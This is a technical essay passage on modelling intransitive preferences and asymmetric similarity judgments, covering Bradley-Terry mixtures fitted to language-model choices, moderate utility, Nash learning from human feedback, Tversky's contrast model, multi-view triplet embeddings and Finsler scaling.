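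*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that we also cannot tell from anonymous answers whether people have a preference. Its model includes people who have no preference but must choose an option. If 60% of answers favour A, 60% of people might firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or 20% might firmly prefer A while the other 80% have no preference and choose at random. A better estimator would not distinguish these cases, but asking people the same question twice would. Everyone in the first population would repeat their choice, compared with 60% in the second. A "no preference" button would also separate them.

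Stronger assumptions can make the groups identifiable. If there are exactly two groups and each follows a Bradley-Terry model, n options require n − 1 scores per group plus the groups' relative size, or 2n − 1 parameters in total. Four options require seven parameters but give only six pairs, so the comparison probabilities cannot determine them all. With five options there are nine parameters and ten pairs, so identification is possible in principle, though special cases like the evenly split populations remain ambiguous. Chatbot data with two answers per prompt are far from sufficient unless the groups' preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

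### Mixtures in language models' choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted such mixtures to the choices of seven open language models. The models chose which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair several times, with four wordings of the question and the two items in both orders.

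The first test used strong stochastic transitivity as the criterion for whether a single ordering could explain the choices. It rejected a single ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations of transitivity remained when each wording and order was analysed separately, so prompt wording and position bias do not explain them.

They then fitted a mixture in which each component has its own scores and rate of random choice. They summarised the result as an effective number of components, which is 2 for two equally common components and about 1.4 if one of the two accounts for 90% of the choices.

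| Source of the choices | Runaway car | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| People | 2.57 | – |

Chawla and colleagues report that the mixture predicts held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model. They interpret the components as different value systems learned from the many people who wrote the training text. That interpretation does not suit OLMo's result for city populations, because these have a correct order and values play no obvious part. The mixture may instead be capturing some other way in which a single Bradley-Terry model fails to fit. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so estimates close to five are the least reliable.

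Violations of strong transitivity do not by themselves show that there are several orderings. Chawla and colleagues list other possible causes, including comparisons on several attributes. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, even a chooser with one fixed ordering can violate strong transitivity.

### Pairs that are hard to compare

The *moderate utility* model keeps one score per option but divides the score gap by a distance d between the options:

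P(A over B) = F((s(A) − s(B)) / d(A, B))

F is an increasing function such as the logistic, and d is a metric. For the same score gap, people choose more consistently between similar options than between dissimilar ones. Two phone plans that differ only in price are easy to compare, but if one has a lower monthly fee and the other has cheaper data, the comparison takes more thought.

According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), He and Natenzon proved that this model can reproduce a set of comparison probabilities exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. One direction of the proof is short. Suppose s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C), and let m be the smaller of the ratios (s(A) − s(B))/d(A, B) and (s(B) − s(C))/d(B, C). Then

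s(A) − s(C) ≥ m × (d(A, B) + d(B, C)) ≥ m × d(A, C)

The second step follows from the triangle inequality. Dividing by d(A, C) shows that the ratio for A and C is at least m, so P(A over C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

The snack choices satisfy this condition because 0.61 is above 0.58. With the logistic function, one solution gives KitKat a score of 4.89, M&M's 3.23 and fruit snacks 0. The distance is 1 between KitKat and M&M's, 10 between M&M's and fruit snacks, and 10.9 between KitKat and fruit snacks. The two chocolate snacks must be very similar, since M&M's has to be at least 9.7 times as far from fruit snacks as from KitKat. As described earlier, differences in taste explain the same figures without such extreme distances. Asking each person the same questions again would help distinguish the two explanations. People with fixed rankings would always make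 the same choice between KitKat and fruit snacks, whereas under moderate utility with shared scores, the same person would sometimes choose differently.

The running example fails the condition because 0.60 is below 0.70. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would fit if the divisor were 1.18 for each neighbouring pair and 4.93 for A and C, but this divisor is not a metric because 4.93 is more than 1.18 + 1.18. Si calls the model that allows any positive divisor *weak utility*. Neither version can produce a preference cycle, since the option with the higher score wins at least half the time.

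Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, predicted that two options are hard to compare when their difference in value is small relative to the distance between them, and easiest to compare when one is better in every respect. They tested this on choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries and between payments at different dates. When questions were repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the most difficult trade-offs than on the easiest. They were also slower, less certain and more often wrong. Neither near-ties in value nor differences between people fully accounted for this.

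The model captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods, and over 90% for lotteries and dated payments. Adding its account of noise to leading models of lotteries and dated payments improved their predictions by 10% to 22%. These results are strong evidence that difficulty varies between pairs, at least when the attributes are numbers. For written answers, a learner would also have to choose a suitable distance, such as the distance between a language model's vectors for the two texts.

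This repair changes the predicted probabilities but still leaves the developer with a single score to optimise.

### The cost of extra parameters

Models with more free parameters need more data because each parameter adds estimation error. For large samples, each parameter raises the average loss on new answers by approximately 1/(2N), where N is the number of training answers. The table applies this approximation to ten options, with n comparisons of each of the 45 pairs.

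| Model | Free parameters | Added loss per new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 0.10/n |
| Two-dimensional vectors | 17 | 0.19/n |
| Two groups | 19 | 0.21/n |
| Four-dimensional vectors | 30 | 0.33/n |
| A separate probability for each pair | 45 | 0.50/n |

In the running example, the misfit of the Bradley-Terry model adds 0.021 to the loss. If the average misfit among ten options is the same size, a model with a separate probability for each pair predicts better than Bradley-Terry only after about 20 comparisons per pair. A model with two-dimensional vectors would need about 4 comparisons per pair if it removed the whole misfit. With fewer comparisons, the richer model mostly fits noise, and some of that noise looks like cyclic preferences.

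Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, limit this problem without fixing the number of dimensions in advance. They estimate the whole table of log-odds but restrict its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. A table that needs few dimensions has few nonzero singular values, so the restriction favours such tables while still allowing many weak influences. Fitting the table is a convex problem, unlike in earlier methods that search for the vectors directly.

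If people compare a share p of all pairs among n options, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most of order

C / √(pn)

where C measures how complex the true table is. No other method can improve on this rate over the same class of tables. When people compare every pair once, doubling the number of options halves the worst-case error under an additive model, but halving the bound for the more flexible model takes four times as many options.

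Lee and Chen report that their models predict results in the computer game StarCraft II better than Bradley-Terry does, and perform robustly for tennis, where transitivity largely holds. In their best model of StarCraft II, more than 70% of triples violate strong transitivity, close to the 75% expected if the three probabilities in each triple were unrelated. Players of that game choose between strategies that counter one another, so the result is weak evidence of how often human preferences violate strong transitivity.

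### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences contain a cycle, a better model predicts them more accurately but leaves open which answer a chatbot should give. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The learner first fits a preference model that takes two answers and returns a comparison probability. It then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

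maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred answer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it is also called the *von Neumann winner*.

In the 70% cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy gives answers A, B and C. The three answers would win against this policy at the following rates:

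- A: 0.5 + 0.2(b − c)
- B: 0.5 + 0.2(c − a)
- C: 0.5 + 0.2(a − b)

To keep all of these at or below 0.5, we need b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so a, b and c must each be 1/3. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time.

Unlike the ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit, this solution does not depend on how often people compared each pair, as long as there is enough data on every pair.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the mixture better reflects a diverse population. In their example, there are three types of people, each with one firm preference and no preference on the other pairs. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If 32.3% of people are of the first type and the rest are split evenly between the other two, a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives answer 1. If the first type is slightly more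 common than the others, the policy always gives answer 2. In both cases, the Nash solution gives each answer about one third of the time.

The jump is smaller in ordinary RLHF, which penalises moving away from the starting policy. With 32.3% of the first type, the fitted scores for answers 1, 2 and 3 are only about 0.01, −0.01 and 0. If the starting policy gives all three answers equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, the trained policy gives answer 1 about 37% of the time, answer 2 about 30% and answer 3 about 33%.

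Munos and colleagues point out that the two objectives can differ even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy gives an answer that scores 10 in 40% of cases and one that scores 0 otherwise, while another policy always gives an answer that scores 3. The first has the higher average reward, 4 against 3, but people prefer its answer only 43% of the time. A system that could produce any answer would always give the one that scores 10, which is best under both objectives. The difference matters when training can reach only some policies.

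Nash learning is harder to train because the opponent changes along with the policy. If the current policy mostly gives A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so simple training can cycle indefinitely. The average of all past policies may approach the equilibrium, but keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage. Munos and colleagues therefore train against a mixture of the current and initial policies. They prove that the latest policy then converges in the simplified case where each answer's probability can be adjusted separately.

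That result applies to a version of the game that penalises both players for moving away from a reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty ensures the game has only one equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) targets the same equilibrium with a different algorithm. Guarantees for other methods are often weaker. For example, the convergence theorems for the General Preference Model and the hybrid's training schedule both concern the average policy, not the latest one.

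### Whether to model cycles, average over them or remove them

The Nash solution can disagree with the Borda order. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so the Borda order puts A first. The Nash solution puts 60% of its weight on C and 20% each on A and B. C gets the most weight because it beats A, which would otherwise benefit from its large lead over B.

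Borda and the Nash solution can also disagree when there is no cycle. In an earlier example, 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Borda puts B first, but the Nash solution always gives A, because A beats both of the others, and 40 people get their last choice. Nash learning produces a mixture only if no answer beats all the others, so it does not in general protect minorities.

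Supporters of the Nash solution can object that the Borda order depends on irrelevant answers. Without C, A would beat B 60–40. Adding C moves B into first place, even though everyone prefers B to C. Supporters of Borda can reply that the rankings of C are useful information, because 40 people like A less than an answer nobody ranks first.

A developer can rank systems without assuming that a true score exists. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define several kinds of score directly from the comparison probabilities, including the average win rate and the time shares described earlier. They also derive confidence intervals that remain valid when a flexible model estimates those probabilities. This approach suits leaderboards, which have to rank systems. The developer still has to choose which kind of score to use, and Frauen and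 colleagues acknowledge that no ranking method is best by every standard.

Others treat cycles as errors to remove. This makes most sense when answers can be right or wrong. If a judge's mistakes create a cycle of equally strong preferences among one correct answer and two incorrect ones, the Nash solution gives an incorrect answer two thirds of the time. Cycles caused by position bias or arbitrary choices between equally good answers also contain no preferences worth preserving. However, when the experiment in the previous section filtered out cyclic comparisons, it found only weak evidence that the filter removed errors.

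Chawla and colleagues object that removing inconsistencies can discard real structure, since the violations they found persisted when the wording and order were fixed. Their evidence shows that much of the inconsistency is systematic, but a systematic pattern can still be a mistake. For example, at most one of the several orderings of city populations can be correct.

When a cycle comes from groups with different preferences, separate scores can serve them better than any single policy. With the three equal groups from the mixture example, the Nash solution gives each person their favourite and their least favourite a third of the time each. Always giving A would please the same share of people overall, but the first group would always get its favourite and the second its least favourite. If each user's group were known, a chatbot could give everyone their favourite.

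The available experiments do not settle the dispute. Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on text summaries and used a language model to judge the results. The cycles used to test the vector models were artificial, and the benchmark gains do not depend on cycles. A more direct test would be to find cycles that persist when the same people answer again, train one chatbot with each objective, and ask those people which chatbot's answers they prefer.

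## Similarity models that relax the rules of distance

When people's similarity judgments break the rules of a metric, a model can be fitted without one of the rules or with more than one distance. Without symmetry, A can be more similar to B than B is to A. Contradictory triplet comparisons usually call for several distances.

### The contrast model

Tversky proposed describing each item by a set of features instead of a position on a map. If item a has the features A and item b has the features B, his *contrast model* gives the similarity of a to b as

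S(a, b) = θ f(shared by A and B) − α f(only in A) − β f(only in B)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights. In the comparison, a is the subject and b is the referent. The weight α is larger than β because people focus on the subject.

Block letters make a simple example if each straight line counts as one feature. E has four lines, F has three of them and I has only the vertical one. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the model gives these similarities:

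| Comparison | Shared lines | Only in subject | Only in referent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F to E | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| E to F | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| E to E | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| I to I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the model, F is more similar to E than E is to F, which agrees with the letter experiment described earlier. E is also more similar to itself than I is to itself, so the model satisfies neither symmetry nor minimality. It also accounts for the earlier finding that adding a shared feature makes two items seem more similar.

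If the prominence of separate features adds up, the formula can be rearranged:

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) f(shared by A and B) − α f(A) − β f(B)

The first term is the same in either order, and each of the others depends on only one item. The similarity of a to b is therefore greater than the similarity of b to a by (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)), which is 0.4 for F and E.

Applying the model to everyday objects requires a list of their features. Tversky asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others to rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. The ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of shared features and −0.36 with the number of distinctive features. These counts predict the ratings fairly well, but the ratings were symmetric, so they did not test the difference between α and β.

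*On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, and concludes that nobody can define the features in advance or independently of context. Tversky acknowledged part of this problem when he noted that every test of his assumptions also tests the experimenter's choice of features. A learner with a free choice of features could fit almost any set of ratings.

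Verguts, Ameel and Storms compared feature matching with distance in a model of how people sort items into categories. The feature-matching version fitted people's choices better when some items lacked a feature, and at least as well in a data set with no missing features. The distance version has to give every item a value on every dimension, which is awkward when a dimension does not apply to an item.

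### A symmetric distance with a term for each item

Asymmetric judgments do not force a learner to give up maps. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a more general model that Holman proposed in 1979 and Robert Nosofsky reviewed in 1991:

similarity of i to j = F(s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j))

Here s is a symmetric similarity, which can be computed from distances on a map, and F is an increasing function. The term r(i) applies when item i is the subject, and c(j) applies when item j is the referent. The contrast model has this form when prominence is additive. Carol Krumhansl's closely related distance-density model of 1978 adds terms to the distance that depend on how many other items lie near each of the two being compared, so the asymmetry comes from the map itself.

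An item's term can also reflect how often people have seen it. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, people rated pairs of colour patches before and after an unrelated task that showed some colours ten times as often as others. Their ratings were significantly more asymmetric afterwards. Because colour patches have few features, an item term explains this result more naturally than a change in which features people consider.

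Item terms can reproduce only some patterns of asymmetry. Let b(i) = r(i) − c(i). Before F is applied, the similarity of i to j exceeds that of j to i by b(i) − b(j). These differences must sum to zero around any loop of items, as log-odds must under the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose F leaves its input unchanged. If people rate A to B 2 points above B to A, and B to C 1 point above C to B, then under the model they must rate A to C 3 points above C to A. With another choice of F the difference might not be 3 points, but A to C would still have to be rated higher. If people rate C to A higher, the asymmetries form a cycle and no item terms can reproduce them. A learner with ratings in both directions can test for such cycles with the methods used for preferences.

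Johannesson tested a version that gives each item a *prominence*. The similarity of i to j is a symmetric similarity multiplied by j's prominence and divided by i's. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries, and eight people did the same for nine colours. He fitted the model to each person's ratings and compared it with a symmetric model that predicts the average of the two ratings for each pair. The average relative error for countries was 0.043 with the prominence model and 0.154 with the symmetric one. For colours it was 0.033 and 0.216.

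The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the prominences. The error measure divides each error by the observed rating and squares it, so the average of the two ratings is not the best symmetric prediction. For ratings of 1 and 3, predicting 2 gives a total error of 1.11, but predicting 1.2 gives only 0.40. Johannesson also fitted the models to some of the ratings and predicted the rest, but he calculated the error over all 72, including those used for fitting. These results do not show how much item terms improve predictions of new judgments.

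The fitted prominences can also be hard to interpret. Prominence did not peak at pure red and fall towards purple and orange, as it should have if pure red were prominent because it is a typical colour.

Item terms are even less useful for triplet comparisons, because a symmetric distance can reproduce their effect exactly, as shown earlier. So neither this model nor the contrast model with additive prominence can reproduce the cycle among the husky, the wolf and the poodle unless its features or weights change with the reference.

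### Several senses of "similar"

Two distances are enough to resolve that cycle. Suppose the husky looks more like the wolf than like the poodle, but the husky weighs 22 kg, the poodle 27 kg and the wolf 40 kg. A person who compares looks when the husky is the reference will choose the wolf. If they compare weight in the other two questions, they will judge the poodle closer to the husky than to the wolf, and the wolf closer to the poodle than to the husky. No single distance fits all three answers, but each answer is correct for the sense of "similar" that the person used.

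A learner that can choose a sense for each answer afterwards can fit any set of answers with two distances. It can list all pairs of items in an arbitrary order and let the first distance increase along the list and the second decrease. In each answer, a person judges one pair closer than another, so the answer must agree with one of the two distances. Even opposite answers to the same question would fit. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that people used two senses. The learner must be given the sense that applied to each answer, or its predictions must be tested on new answers.

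Zhang, Maji and Tomioka (2015), in *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons*, use a separate set of answers for each sense, which they call a *view*. For example, one bird may resemble a second in its head and a third in its back, so they tell people which part to compare. They then fit all the distances together. Each item i has one shared list of coordinates, x(i), and each view t has its own weight matrix, M(t):

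d²(i, j) in view t = (x(i) − x(j))ᵀ M(t) (x(i) − x(j))

Every M(t) is positive semidefinite, so each view has an ordinary Mahalanobis distance over the shared coordinates. Training minimises the hinge loss over all triplets, with penalties on the size of the coordinates and matrices. The matrix penalty also favours views that use only a few dimensions. Training alternates between updating the coordinates and the matrices.

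Sharing coordinates reduces the number of values to learn. With 200 items, six views and ten dimensions, six separate maps need 12,000 coordinates. The joint model needs 2,000 coordinates and 55 matrix entries per view, or 2,330 values in total.

Zhang and colleagues compared joint learning with fitting each view independently and with pooling all the answers into one map. They used synthetic points, landmarks on pictures of aeroplanes, facial attributes and judgments of birds. Only the bird data came from people judging similarity. Crowd workers split nine birds into those similar to a reference bird and those dissimilar to it. Each pairing of a similar bird with a dissimilar one gave a triplet, so a split of four and five gave 20. The workers saw either whole birds or one of five cropped parts, such as the beak or wing.

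The table shows how much each method reduced the error on test triplets relative to independent maps, averaged over different amounts of training data. Agreement is the share of triplets that have the same answer in two views, which would be about 0.5 for unrelated views.

| Data | Agreement between views | Joint learning | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, judged by people | 0.53 | −4.6% | −8.0% |
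| Faces | 0.59 | 6.5% | −56% |
| Synthetic, evenly spread | 0.60 | 26% | −40% |
| Synthetic, clustered | 0.69 | 44% | −29% |
| Aeroplanes | 0.85 | 35% | 23% |

Pooling the views helped only for the aeroplanes, where the views mostly agreed. Joint learning did well on all the computed similarities but was worse than independent maps on the human judgments overall, though it helped with the birds when there were few triplets. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner 3,000 triplets from each of five views and only 100 to 1,000 from the sixth. Joint learning predicted the sixth view better until that view had about 700 triplets.

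The low agreement between the bird views could mean that people judge each part differently, or that the crowd's answers were noisy. The experiment divided triplets into training and test sets, so triplets from one worker's answer could appear in both. Testing on new displays would better show how well the method predicts new judgments.

If nobody recorded the views, the learner has to infer them. Zhang and colleagues mention a method by Amid and Ukkonen that does this and suggest combining it with their own.

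### Distances that depend on direction

A learner can also put the asymmetry into the geometry of the map. Dagès, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Finsler Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, use a *Finsler* geometry, in which the length of a path can depend on the direction of travel. In their version, the distance from x to y is

d(x, y) = ‖y − x‖ + ω · (y − x)

where ω is a fixed vector shorter than 1. If ω points upwards and has length 0.5, travelling up 2 units gives a distance of 3 and travelling down 2 units gives a distance of 1. A sideways journey has the same distance both ways.

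This drops symmetry but keeps the other metric rules. The distance between different points stays positive because ω has length less than 1, so the second term can never cancel the whole straight-line distance. The triangle inequality also holds, because the straight-line part satisfies it and the second term depends only on the difference in height between the ends, so taking a detour doesn't change its total.

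Dagès and colleagues fit the map by minimising the squared differences between its distances and the observed dissimilarities, in both directions between each pair of items. Their algorithm improves the map step by step, but may stop at a local minimum. They also prove that if the dissimilarities are symmetric and fit an ordinary flat map exactly, the method returns that map with every item at the same height, so the extra dimension adds no asymmetry.

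For human similarity, prominent items would sit lower on the map, so they would be closer as referents than as subjects. The distances in the two directions differ by 2ω · (y − x), so height acts as an item term. This model therefore has the same limits as the models with item terms and cannot reproduce a cycle of asymmetries.

A Finsler geometry in which ω varies from place to place could reproduce a cycle of asymmetries, as in a whirlpool, where swimming one way around the centre is easier than swimming the other way, all the way round. But the shortest paths would usually be curved, and distances would be harder to calculate. Dagès and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler version puts all asymmetry in one dimension, so it may not separate two independent causes.

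They tested the method on a rolled-up surface with artificial asymmetry, travel times in water currents, a synthetic company hierarchy and six directed networks, including citation networks, but not on human similarity judgments. On all six networks, the method reproduced path lengths more accurately than a symmetric map, which is unsurprising because the lengths depend on direction. In a harder test, they compared it with six other methods at predicting missing links in the same networks, both whether a link exists and which way it points. It had the best result in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

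### What each model gives up

The table compares the models, assuming that feature prominence adds up in the contrast model, that the item terms stay fixed and that ω is constant.

| Model | Assumption it drops | Can fit a triplet cycle | Nearest-neighbour search | Held-out human similarity judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast model | Symmetry and minimality | No | Possible with feature vectors | Not tested |
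| Distance with item terms | Symmetry | No | Possible with an extra coordinate | No strict test |
| Several distances | One distance for all questions | Yes | Fast within each view | Better only with few triplets |
| Finsler map | Symmetry | No | Needs a search that handles direction | Not tested |

*Nearest-neighbour search* finds the items most similar to a given one, and fast methods do this without checking every item. These methods can still work when the model adds an item term g(x) to the squared distance. The learner gives each candidate x an extra coordinate of √g(x) and the reference an extra coordinate of zero, so the ordinary squared distance between them includes g(x). If some values of g are negative, adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative without changing the order.

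A search on a Finsler map can still use the triangle inequality to rule out groups of distant items, but the software must keep track of direction. A model with several distances can use ordinary search within each view, but the system must determine which view the user wants.

A learner may also reuse the fitted space for rewards, as in the robot experiments that learned similarity before preferences. The joint model's shared coordinates suit this because they include differences from every view, and a reward can weight those differences differently from any of the distances. If a model has a separate term for each item, the learner must estimate that term for each new item. In a Finsler map, height may represent only which items people treat as prominent, so a reward that uses it could favour familiar options over better ones. None of these four studies trained a reward on its fitted features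 or coordinates, so it is unclear whether relaxing the rules of distance would help reward learning.
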